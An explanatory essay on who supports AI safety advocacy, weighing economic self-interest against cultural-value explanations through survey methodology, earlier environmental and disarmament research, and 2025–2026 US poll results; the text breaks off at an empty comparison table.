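# Who supports AI safety advocacy, and why: economic position, cultural values and the evidence

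## What AI safety advocacy asks for, and how support for it is measured

AI safety advocacy is the organized effort to have advanced artificial intelligence regulated, limited or halted because of the harm it could cause, including catastrophe. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have warned of such harm since the early 2000s, but public campaigning is recent. Early in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. The letter drew headlines but, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, had no effect on the industry's pace. In May of that year, according to PauseAI's *FAQ*, the volunteer group announced its first protest, outside the offices of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Campaigners have since asked governments for various measures,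 and they often cite polls as proof that the public agrees.

Two competing explanations for who supports AI safety advocacy are people's economic position and their cultural values. Testing either one requires measuring support, and "support" can mean several different things.

### The demands

The mildest demand is for mandatory standards. One version appears in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a US group that favors regulation. This version would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models to guard against extreme risks, such as an AI that creates bioweapons or evades human control. Outside audits would add a check by someone other than the developer. The poll included a related question comparing required review with voluntary review, although required review need not involve an outside auditor.

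PauseAI goes further and wants an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to build provably safe ones and the systems are under democratic control. Almost all existing AI would stay legal. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes a recent London march by Pause AI UK at which hundreds of people made a similar demand.

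Other campaigners want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The Future of Life Institute organized a statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably. The statement launched on October 22, 2025, and its mix of signatories drew attention, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A newer group, Stop The AI Race, wants the United States and China to sign a treaty banning superintelligence. About 150 people rallied for such a treaty outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*.

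The labels "pause" and "ban" overlap. The "ban" in the AI Policy Institute's poll would bar systems more powerful than today's, which is close to what PauseAI calls a pause. The Decoder reported that Stuart Russell, co-author of a well-known AI textbook, said the superintelligence statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A percentage in favor of "a pause" or "a ban" therefore means little without the wording of the poll question.

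### Concern, policy support, salience and participation

A 2025 review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues), distinguishes what people think about a subject from what they feel about it and how they act. Researchers have mostly studied what people think. In a database of 189 public opinion studies on AI, 88 percent of the questions are about knowledge, beliefs and evaluations, 4 percent are about feelings and 7 percent are about behavior.

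A different division is more useful for a political demand. *Concern* is a stated worry about AI's effects. *Policy support* is agreement with a specific policy. *Salience* is how much the issue matters to someone compared with other issues. *Participation* is acting on a view by joining, protesting, donating, contacting officials or voting on it.

Measured support for AI safety advocacy can depend on whether a survey measures worry, policy views, priorities or action. For example, a woman who worries about AI and agrees that governments should pause its development could count as a supporter on the first two measures but not the others, if she ranks AI last among ten national issues and has never done anything about it.

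| Question | Her answer | How the pollster counts her |
|---|---|---|
| Are you more concerned or more excited about AI? | More concerned | As worried |
| Should governments pause the development of more powerful AI? | Yes | As a supporter of a pause |
| Which issue matters most to your vote? | The cost of living | As a cost-of-living voter |
| Have you donated, protested or contacted an official about AI? | No | As inactive |

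All four results would be accurate, and a campaigner and an opponent could both quote her.

Researchers can distinguish concern about AI from support for regulating it by asking about them separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and in a separate question asked how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) studied views of regulation in the European Union using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. Interest in AI and active searching for information were associated with awareness of EU rules but not directly linked to support for legal requirements. That support depended heavily on whether respondents thought existing regulation was adequate. This suggests that people who worry about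 AI but trust current law may not want more regulation, though a model of this kind cannot by itself establish causation.

Support also falls when the policies are specific and immediate. Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025) found that Americans backed a wide range of AI policies in the abstract, but were less enthusiastic about putting specific ones into effect now, and more of them called those policies bad ideas.

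Salience is hard to measure because listing issues in a survey question influences people's answers. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58 percent chose the economy when it was on a list of five issues, but only 35 percent named it when the question was open-ended, and 43 percent then gave an answer that was not on the list. Listing AI would presumably raise its share in the same way, so an open-ended question is a stricter test of whether anyone votes on it.

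### What people are worried about

Our imagined respondent might have been thinking of her job, her children's use of chatbots, misinformation, the power of a few companies, loss of human control over AI systems, or extinction. Campaigners often deliberately combine these worries. The superintelligence statement cites economic upheaval, loss of control, threats to civil liberties and possible extinction, and a single signature covers them all. Public First found that Americans saw misinformation as the biggest risk from AI, with most other risks close behind.

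Broad survey questions make it harder to test whether economic position or cultural values explain support. A clerk who wants AI regulated to protect her wages and an engineer who fears extinction would both agree that "AI requires regulation", so a poll that asks only this question cannot separate economic self-interest from other motives. Other questions combine several concerns in one option. The AI Policy Institute offered voters a local data center with guardrails covering safety, security, transparency, extreme risk and worker protections, and a voter could choose it for the worker protections alone. Pew Research Center advises pollsters to ask about one thing at a time for this reason.

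Survey respondents asked about "AI" may picture a chatbot, a driverless car or facial recognition, and Dreksler and colleagues note that attitudes vary a good deal between applications. Safety advocates mostly use the term to mean a small number of very powerful systems that few respondents have any experience of.

### Samples

Pollsters find online respondents in two main ways. For a *probability panel*, they pick home addresses or telephone numbers at random and invite the people they reach to join. An *opt-in sample* consists of people who volunteer, often through advertisements or websites that pay for completed surveys. In 2021 Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each kind, each with about 5,000 US adults, and compared the results with official figures on 28 subjects. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports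 average errors of 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the panels. Among adults under 30, the average errors were 11.2 and 3.6 points, on a slightly shorter list of subjects. Opt-in polls are therefore weak evidence of how young people view AI.

Much of the trouble with online opt-in polls comes from bogus respondents, who answer carelessly to collect the reward and tend to say "yes" to everything. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested remedies on 11,114 opt-in respondents, one in ten of whom claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone who failed this or any of three similar trap questions cut the share who said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions from 7 to 1 percent. However, 7 percent of the remaining sample still gave nonsensical or otherwise problematic written answers, down from 12 percent.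 Matching respondents to voter records made the yes-saying worse, mainly because it removed honest people who had declined to give their names.

All three probability panels in the 2021 test overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, because politically engaged people are more likely to join and stay. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure. Probability panels may also overcount people who act on their views of AI. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18 percent of 112 AI studies used probability sampling.

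### Wording, sponsors and thin knowledge

Some people agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured it by randomly showing people either a claim about election news or its negation. If wording had no effect, the share accepting the claim would equal the share rejecting its negation. The two shares differed by 10 to 15 percentage points on a low-quality opt-in platform and by about 5 on a better panel. The bias may be larger or smaller for questions about AI, but it raises measured support for whichever policy the pollster states.

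The finding on education matters more for understanding who supports regulation. Decades of research suggest that less educated people agree more readily with survey statements. But on the low-quality platform, people who claimed postgraduate degrees were the most prone to agree, and on the better panel education made no difference. Cruz and colleagues attribute the first result to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, whom attention checks did not fully remove. An agree/disagree question can therefore create a link between education and support for AI rules where none exists, and the direction of that link may depend on where the pollster bought the sample.

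The usual remedy for respondents' tendency to agree with a statement is forced choice, in which they pick between two opposing statements. Their answers then depend on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked about banning a local data center, using identical wording for the ban, 57 percent chose the ban over a data center with no AI-specific rules and 38 percent chose it over a data center with safeguards.

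Sponsors choose those alternatives. The AI Policy Institute's "no regulation" option placed all responsibility on users, which made it a weak alternative to mandatory standards. The Future of Life Institute announced its superintelligence statement together with a poll, and *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) put the public's opposition in the headline. The institute also published *New Poll* (2026) beside its own declaration of principles.

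These concerns don't make the poll results false. Both organizations have asked respondents to choose between opposing statements, which is better practice, and the AI Policy Institute published the nineteen-point fall in support for a data center ban. But reporting that people prefer standards to a ban doesn't hurt a group that wants standards. It would be more telling if a poll left out a policy's downsides. In Pew's best-known example of how mentioning them changes answers, 68 percent of Americans favored invading Iraq in January 2003, but only 43 percent did when the question mentioned thousands of possible US casualties. For an AI pause, the nearest equivalent is the possibility that China would take the lead, and Public First found Americans torn over whether slowing AI would be worth that.

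Selective reporting can mislead even when the survey questions are fair. In a British government survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 28 percent of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14 percent thought the reverse, and 43 percent thought the risks and benefits were equal. A press office could report only that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, leaving out the largest group.

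Finally, many respondents have no settled opinion. In 2022 the polling company Ipsos asked Britons about a politician it had made up, and 12 percent claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about him. People without a settled opinion build an answer from whatever is on their minds, including the previous question. Someone who has just called AI a risk may feel bound to agree that it needs regulation. Yet only 11 percent of the questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used offer a "don't know" option. Adding one is sensible but would not solve the problem. On Cruz and colleagues' better panel, wording effects were strongest when "not sure" was available.

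### Sampling error in small groups

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance. The margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people surveyed. The margin is widest when p is one half, when it is about ±3 percentage points for 1,000 people and about ±8 for a subgroup of 150.

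Suppose a poll finds that 62 percent of 150 high earners and 60 percent of 150 low earners favor a pause. The poll is too small to show that the two groups agree. Each group's figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the gap between them has a margin of √(8² + 8²), or about 11 points. True support among high earners could be anywhere from 9 points lower than among low earners to 13 points higher. To rule out a gap of more than 3 points, a pollster who observed no gap at all would need over 2,100 people in each group.

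The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible" because Democrats and Republicans were two to six points apart on its main safety questions. Its poll of 1,007 people has a stated margin of error of ±4.2 points. This is wider than the standard formula gives for a sample of that size, presumably because weighting the answers to match the electorate makes the estimates less precise. If each party supplied about 350 respondents, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be roughly seven to ten points, so a reported gap of five points could reflect no real difference or one of more than ten points.

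The margin-of-error formula accounts only for random sampling error. Pew's opt-in samples of 5,000 people had a nominal margin of ±1.4 points, but their estimates differed from official figures by four times that much on average.

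## Two explanations of support and what each predicts

The economic explanation of support for AI safety advocacy is that people who expect to lose work, income or standing to AI want it restrained, while people who expect to profit from it do not. The cultural explanation is that support depends on how people think society should be ordered, and above all on how much inequality they will accept. Scholars argued over both explanations from the 1960s to the 1980s, when they were trying to work out who supported environmental protection and nuclear disarmament.

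### The economic explanation

The economic argument has three premises. AI makes some people worse off, those people know it, and they respond by supporting restraint.

The first premise fits AI better than it fits most technologies. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues point out that popular accounts of AI often have clear losers, such as workers who lose their jobs to automation and minorities who face discrimination from automated decisions. They suggest that views on governing AI may therefore depend unusually heavily on who people think will gain and lose.

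The second premise is shakier, because workers may not know whether AI will help or hurt them. A translator whose agency has switched to machine translation knows it has hurt her, but an accountant who reads that AI can do half her tasks doesn't know whether her firm will dismiss her or give her twice as many clients. Occupational exposure scores have the same ambiguity. They count the tasks that AI could do or speed up, so a worker with a high score could be laid off or get a raise. If workers with high scores don't support regulation more than other workers do, they may be ignoring their interests, or the scores may not measure those interests.

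As for the third premise, a threatened worker has other options. She can retrain, ask her union to bargain over automation or vote for better unemployment benefits. Safety advocacy may not offer her much. PauseAI's treaty would leave almost all of today's systems legal, so it would not bring back the translator's clients. It would do more for someone whose job is safe from those systems but not from their successors. On purely economic grounds, we should expect workers to support rules on replacing staff more strongly than rules on bioweapons or a ban on superintelligence.

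People can also lose out from AI without losing their jobs. A radiologist might keep her salary while the skill that earned her respect becomes widely available at low cost. If lost status motivates support, some of the strongest support should come from well-paid professionals. Or a worker's pay might rise slightly while the owners of AI companies become enormously richer. She is better off, but she gains far less than they do because she owns no stock.

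These variants make the economic explanation more plausible but harder to test. If poor clerks, well-paid radiologists and everyone without shares all count as losers, almost any pattern of support would fit the explanation. To test it, a researcher has to say beforehand which kind of loss is supposed to lead to support.

### How well self-interest predicts policy views

Political scientists have tested the link between personal stakes and policy views on many other issues, and have usually found little support for the economic explanation. Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, studied American voters' views on unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighborhoods to end racial segregation. They compared measures of short-term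 self-interest with what they called symbolic attitudes, such as party identification and liberal or conservative ideology. Symbolic attitudes predicted policy preferences and voting much better than self-interest, which had very little effect on either. *The impact of self-interest on attitudes* (1997) similarly reports that surveys have rarely found significant effects of self-interest on what ordinary citizens think about public issues.

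The comparison is somewhat biased against self-interest as an explanation. Ideology and policy views are both opinions given in the same interview, so we should expect them to correlate. Job loss is a fact about someone's circumstances, and it only roughly indicates what they have at stake in a particular policy.

According to unsigned study notes on adambrown.info, David Sears and Carolyn Funk defined self-interest as only the short- to medium-term effect of an issue on the material well-being of a person's own life. That leaves out long-term interests, psychological benefits and gains to a group the person belongs to. Their objection therefore applies most strongly to the job-loss version of the economic explanation. It applies less to lost status, which need not cost anyone money, or to resentment of a class of owners.

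Everyone has a stake in not being killed by AI, including the engineers who build it, so this stake cannot explain why some people support a pause and others don't. Differences in support would have to come from how likely people think extinction is.

According to the same notes, Sears and Funk did find exceptions, as self-interest had significant effects on issues with clear and direct consequences for the individual, especially taxes. Dennis Chong, Jack Citrin and Patricia Conley similarly argued, according to other notes on adambrown.info, that people follow their interests more when they have a clear stake or when someone has prompted them to think about it. People are more likely to follow their values when they have less at stake or have been prompted to think about society.

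AI's effect on a particular person's income is still mostly a guess, unlike a tax bill. This research therefore leads us to expect weak effects of self-interest today, though they could grow if employers began to name AI in dismissal letters. If people who have lost work to AI are no more supportive of restraint than their neighbors, defenders of the economic explanation can no longer attribute weak effects to unclear stakes.

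### The cultural explanation

The cultural explanation comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), they asked how people decide which dangers to guard against, since nobody can know all the dangers they face, yet everyone has to act as if they did. A review in The New York Review of Books retells one of the book's examples, about a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning to worry about.

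Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people pick out the dangers that help defend their way of life. If a society can blame a misfortune on those who break its rules, the misfortune becomes a reason to keep the rules. Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, gives their example of the Hima of Uganda, who believed that cattle would fall sick if women came into contact with them. This belief preserved herding as men's work.

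Douglas compared societies on two dimensions. *Grid* is how much rank and fixed roles govern what people may do. In a high-grid society, this depends on their age, sex or office, while in a low-grid society people deal with each other as equals. *Group* is how tightly people belong to a bounded collective. Members of a strong group depend on one another and distinguish sharply between insiders and outsiders, while people in a weak group mostly look after themselves. Combining the two dimensions gives four ways of life.

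| Way of life | Grid | Group | Dangers expected to cause most concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | High | Strong | Crime, unrest and defiance of authority |
| Egalitarianism | Low | Strong | Pollution and large-scale technology |
| Individualism | Low | Weak | War, overregulation and other threats to free exchange |
| Fatalism | High | Weak | No consistent pattern, because bad luck seems unavoidable |

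Egalitarians are the most relevant group for AI. Wildavsky (1982), in *Pollution as Moral Coercion*, gave two reasons why they would look for dangers that count against markets and hierarchies. One is that they object morally to markets for producing unequal rewards and to hierarchies for ranking people, and a disaster caused by a large company discredits both. He argued that activists targeted nuclear power because it symbolized the existing order so well, although he thought the evidence showed that other energy sources were more dangerous. Nuclear plants are huge and belong to big companies, and critics could describe their dangers as hidden, involuntary and irreversible.

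His other reason is that a shared outside threat holds egalitarian groups together. Because they reject authority, these groups can't order their members to stay, and they tend to split. The threat has to be enormous, because people can repair or replace a technology that is merely defective, but only radical change will do if it endangers human life itself. Wildavsky thought this explained why predictions of doom were spreading through American politics.

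His theory readily describes campaigners against superintelligence, who warn of an irreversible catastrophe caused by a handful of very rich companies and accept only a halt as the cure. It also predicts that individualists and hierarchists should resist restraint. Individualists welcome risk as opportunity. Hierarchists trust technology partly because hierarchical organizations have produced it, and they expect later generations to fix any mistakes. The prediction is less certain for hierarchists, since an AI that evades human control would flagrantly challenge authority.

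Wildavsky was not a neutral observer. He wrote the essay for the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called egalitarian groups "sectarian" and described their warnings as a political weapon. But his argument applies to everyone, so if egalitarians exaggerate dangers that embarrass companies, individualists should be just as prone to dismiss those dangers.

### Turning ways of life into survey questions

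Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, made the first survey scales for these outlooks in the early 1990s, with a separate scale for each way of life. The law professor Dan Kahan describes their serious faults in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. Later researchers found that people's answers within a scale were often inconsistent with each other, and that people commonly scored high on rival scales. The theory makes no definite prediction about what someone who is both a strong egalitarian and a strong hierarchist will fear.

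Another weakness of Dake's egalitarianism scale was that some of its statements were about science and technology. One was that "current big institutions and technological growth" hinder sharing and brotherhood, and another was that the misuse of scientific knowledge is a serious problem. People who agree with these statements will tend to worry about nuclear power, but partly because the scale itself measures attitudes to technology.

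Kahan and his collaborators replaced the separate scales with two continuous ones. The hierarchy-egalitarianism scale measures grid, with statements about equal rights, sex roles, discrimination and the distribution of wealth. The individualism-communitarianism scale measures group, with statements about free markets and about whether society should meet everyone's basic needs. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement on a four- or six-point scale. Each person gets a single score on each dimension, so nobody can be at both ends of it. In US samples, both scales consistently score above 0.70 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers within a scale are related and has a maximum of 1.

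In the long version of the individualism scale, 12 of the 17 statements favor individualism. A respondent who agrees with everything would therefore look like an individualist. The short version avoids this by giving each scale six statements, three favoring each end.

Another problem with using the scales to study regulation is that one of the individualism statements is that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money. A person who agrees with it will probably oppose AI regulation too, but this tells us little more than that she dislikes regulation. The egalitarianism statements are mostly about race, sex and wealth, so a link between them and support for AI rules would be more informative.

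Kahan also changed the explanation of why values affect fears. Douglas and Wildavsky had explained a belief by its usefulness to a way of life, and critics objected that a way of life cannot make anyone believe anything. Kahan looked for the cause in individual psychology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues mention some possible causes from this research: values may define the groups people identify with, make people react emotionally to certain dangers, and bias how people take in information.

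Kahan's version of the theory left out fatalism, which he doubted was a worldview at all, and he accepts that his scales may work poorly outside the United States. Some cultural theorists disagree with him more deeply. They think outlooks belong to institutions, and that people change theirs as they move between work, home and university. Kahan doubts this but knows of no experiment that has settled the question. If those theorists are right, a survey that measures someone's values once, at home, will miss much of what the theory describes.

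Cultural values correlate with concern about environmental risks in the directions Douglas and Wildavsky expected, but only modestly. Lord cites a meta-analysis of 17 studies, all using Dake's scales or variants of them, in which concern had an average correlation of 0.20 with egalitarianism, −0.13 with individualism and −0.08 with hierarchy. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 4 percent for egalitarianism and concern.

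Correlations also do not show that values cause concern. Lord tried to test this with a survey experiment on 594 people in Britain, some of whom were reminded of their own mortality and then read material meant to make them more egalitarian. The material did not change their values, so the experiment could not show whether a change in values would have changed their fears. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume that values shape attitudes to AI and not the reverse, because, they argued, AI has not been prominent enough in public debate to alter anyone's basic outlook. That assumption was reasonable when they ran their surveys in 2021, but it becomes less safe as AI becomes more prominent in politics.

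### Whether the theory explains away real dangers

An obvious objection to Douglas and Wildavsky is that some dangers are real, and a reviewer raised it in The New York Review of Books in September 1982. The Hima believed that a person who ate vegetables and then drank milk would contaminate the cows. The reviewer observed that vegetables in someone's stomach do not make cows sick, but most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease, and the book did not emphasize this difference. Douglas had taught for years in London, not far from a liquefied gas plant on the Thames. A British government report of 1978 had estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a single accident there would kill more than 1,500 people, which is enough to explain, without sociology, why the neighbors might be afraid.

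Douglas and Wildavsky ended the book by recommending resilient central institutions that could cope with the unexpected. The reviewer also argued that they could just as well have concluded that a world of fast-changing technology needs plenty of small alarmist groups to alert everyone to new dangers in time.

Wildavsky accepted that physical pollution was real and suggested that libertarians set aside a fixed budget for dealing with it. But he also thought that sweeping condemnations of technology had no direct physical cause, and here his theory goes too far. We can't learn whether AI is dangerous from the fact that egalitarians are quicker to fear it, because they could still be right. The theory is better at explaining why people who face the same evidence disagree than why concern rises or falls over time, since values change slowly. If alarm about AI rose sharply among both egalitarians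 and individualists, the likelier cause would be something AI had done.

### Earlier disputes over the environment and the bomb

In the 1970s researchers expected environmentalists to be well off. *The Social Bases of Environmental Concern* (Van Liere and Dunlap, 1980) reviewed 21 US studies and the reasons scholars had given for this expectation. One was that people are freer to care about things like clean rivers once they have met their basic needs. Another was that people used to pleasant surroundings notice when those surroundings deteriorate. A third was that the middle class is more active in politics generally. Frederick Buttel and William Flinn argued instead that workers should be at least as concerned, because they live and work in the dirtiest places.

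Income was a poor predictor of environmental concern. People who were more educated, more liberal or younger were usually more concerned. One study in the review, by Van Liere and Dunlap themselves, measured several kinds of support in the same people. Support for environmental regulation had a correlation of 0.23 with liberal ideology, 0.10 with education and −0.12 with income, so richer people were slightly less favorable. Public action on the environment had a correlation of only 0.03 with liberal ideology, but 0.16 with education and 0.12 with occupational prestige. These correlations are small and come from one study, but they suggest that the people who agree with a cause may differ from the people who act on it. Van Liere and Dunlap reported that critics suspected the idea of environmentalism as a middle-class concern came from studies of members of environmental organizations, who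 may not resemble the wider public.

Their review covered only simple correlations, and they warned that the evidence rarely showed which explanation of a pattern was correct. Later research focused more on values. *Social Structural and Social Psychological Bases of Environmental Concern* (Dietz, Stern and Guagnano, 1998) described the links between environmental concern and social position as weak but reliable, and its links with attitudes, beliefs and worldviews as stronger. The advantage of comparing one opinion with another applies here too.

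The sociologist Frank Parkin had met the same puzzle in the British peace movement. His *Middle Class Radicalism* (1968) studied the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, whose supporters were largely educated and middle-class. Many had jobs in teaching, social work and other welfare or creative professions, and relatively few worked in business. Parkin saw no material interest that would explain their politics. He argued that they wanted moral reforms and found satisfaction in expressing their values, whereas working-class radicals mostly wanted economic reforms. He also thought that their values came before their jobs, and that people with radical views chose professions in which they would not have to serve commercial ends.

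This complicates any study of AI that compares occupations. If teachers support a pause more than sales managers do, the reason may be that AI threatens teachers more, or that egalitarians are more likely to become teachers. Some later theorists of a "new class" of educated professionals thought Parkin had missed a material interest, because people who work in public services gain when the state grows at the expense of business.

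The political scientist Ronald Inglehart tried to connect economic conditions with values. From 1971 onward, he argued that people give priority to whatever was scarce when they were young. In his view, people who grew up amid poverty or war continue to put economic and physical security first, while those who grew up in secure and prosperous times care more about self-expression, participation and the quality of life. He called this second set of priorities postmaterialist. In his best-known survey question, people chose the two most important of four national goals: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions and protecting free speech. He classified those who chose the last two as postmaterialists.

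In Inglehart's account, a person's current income matters less than how secure their childhood was. He used postmaterialism to explain the growth of environmental and peace movements after the 1960s, but it fits AI safety less well because supporters can have both kinds of goals. Wanting democratic control over AI sounds postmaterialist, while wanting to keep a job or avoid being killed is clearly materialist.

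Each explanation has trouble explaining when support rises. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for most of their lives, yet feeling against them surged only around 1982. The reviewer attributed this to the new arms race. Neither people's incomes nor their values could have changed fast enough to explain the surge.

### Conscience constituents and elite cues

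Parkin's disarmers are *conscience constituents*, a term the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald used in a 1977 article on social movements. Constituents give a movement money, time or other resources, while adherents only agree with it. Conscience constituents give these resources even though they would not benefit directly from the movement's success. McCarthy and Zald stressed that grievances are more common than movements because organizing takes resources, and people with resources to spare are often not the ones with the grievance.

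Economic reasoning supports the same conclusion. If governments agree to pause AI, a threatened clerk benefits whether or not she marched, so she has little material reason to give up a Saturday. A movement full of secure professionals would therefore be poor evidence that threatened workers don't want restraint, since those workers might just have less time and money to give. The concept of a conscience constituent is also harder to apply when the goal is preventing extinction, because everyone would benefit and, strictly speaking, nobody would qualify. It is clearer for goals such as protecting other people's jobs.

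Political leaders may matter more than either stakes or values. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that when people answer a survey, much of what comes to mind is what they have heard from politicians and other elites through the news. People who follow politics closely receive more of these messages and reject those that clash with their existing loyalties. The most attentive citizens are the most likely to adopt a view that leaders of both parties share. When leaders disagree, attentive citizens divide along party lines much more than inattentive ones do.

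Zaller's account could also explain any party gap over AI. Democrats might favor regulation because they are more egalitarian, or because they are taking cues from Democratic politicians. If cues are responsible, the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely, and it should shrink or reverse when party leaders change their positions, whereas egalitarian values would change far more slowly.

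### Where the explanations overlap

A history teacher with a secure post might support a pause because she thinks AI will put call-center workers out of a job. Her reason is economic but *sociotropic*, meaning that it concerns the effect on society rather than on herself. It may also be egalitarian, if she objects that low-paid workers will lose their jobs while shareholders profit. If a pollster asked for her main worry about AI, she would say "jobs", and someone reading the results could easily mistake her answer for evidence for the economic explanation.

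Such people may be common. According to notes on adambrown.info, Funk argued in 2000 that self-interest and concern for society both affect opinion, and that concern for society weakens the effect of self-interest. A survey can distinguish the two by asking about each, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did with the benefits people expect from AI for themselves and for society. It would also need to measure values, since an individualist and an egalitarian could expect the same layoffs but disagree about whether government should prevent them.

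Statistical controls won't fully separate the effects of economic position and values. If Inglehart was right that economic security shapes values, comparing only people with the same values will hide part of the effect of economic position. And if values shape careers, as Parkin argued, comparing only people in the same occupation will hide part of the effect of values. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by showing a random half of a sample a report about AI and layoffs and seeing whose views change. If self-interest is at work, a bookkeeper should react most to news about bookkeepers, whereas an egalitarian should react regardless of who is laid off.

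The predictions below take each explanation in its pure form. For the economic one, this means self-interest, with job loss as the main variant.

| | Economic explanation | Cultural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Low earners are more supportive if they are more exposed to job loss; people with large shareholdings are least supportive. If lost status matters, some high earners are supportive too | Little difference between rich and poor people who hold the same values |
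| Occupation | Support is highest in jobs that AI could replace and lowest in jobs that it makes more valuable | Differences arise mainly because values lead people into different jobs |
| Party | Little difference between people with the same stakes | Parties with more egalitarian voters are more supportive; elite cues could widen or reverse the gap |
| Values | Little effect among people with the same stakes | Egalitarians are most supportive and individualists least |
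| Protest membership | Threatened workers join, if they can afford the time and money | Egalitarians join even when their own jobs are secure |
| Effect of job news | Support rises mainly among people whose own work is at risk | Support rises mainly among egalitarians, whatever their work, especially if companies are to blame |

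## Polls of the general public: age, sex, education, income and party

US pollsters routinely report results by party and age, and often by sex, education and income, so polls from 2025 and 2026 offer a first, rough test of both explanations.

### Young adults since 2021

Since 2021, Pew has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew rotates the first two answers and always puts "equally" last (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the latest round, on June 22–28, 2026, it surveyed 3,488 members of its probability panel, with a margin of error of ±1.8 points. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned than excited. That share was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then rose to 52 percent in 2023 and has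 barely changed since.

Overall concern has been flat because age groups have moved in opposite directions. In 2023, adults under 30 were the least concerned age group, at 42 percent. By 2026, a majority of them were more concerned than excited, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 had fallen by 12 points. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25 percent in 2021 to 11 percent in 2026.

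| Age | More concerned than excited, 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Expect AI to mean fewer US jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Fear of job losses may explain part of this. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years rose by 12 points, more than in any other age group, and their concern rose by 16 points. The four age groups rank in the same order by the change in each measure. People aged 50 to 64 had the smallest rise in job pessimism and were the only group whose concern fell. But four age groups are very few data points, and something else could have caused both trends.

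Young adults also seem more worried about the job market than about their own jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, reached through randomly dialed numbers on March 19–23, 2026. In Gen Z, which Quinnipiac defines as people born from 1997 to 2008, 81 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, the highest share of any generation. Among employed Gen Z adults, 26 percent were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, compared with 30 percent of all employed adults. In the spring wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 percent of people under 30 worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44 percent of people aged 30 to 49.

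This looks more like sociotropic concern than self-interest, although a question about "your job" can miss a personal stake. For example, a student without a job may worry that she won't find entry-level work when she graduates.

### The main gaps

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability panel about AI twice, reaching 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320, mostly the same people, between June 16 and July 19. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC ran a poll on September 24–28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the poll, and *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the figures by group. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from Ipsos's probability panel on October 9–13, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society,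 oppose more data centers* reports the results. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on June 10–11.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage for the group named first. A dash means these sources do not report the comparison.

| Poll (2026) and answer | Democrats / Republicans | Youngest / oldest | Women / men | Degree / no degree | Under $50,000 / over $200,000 |
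|---|---|---|---|---|---|
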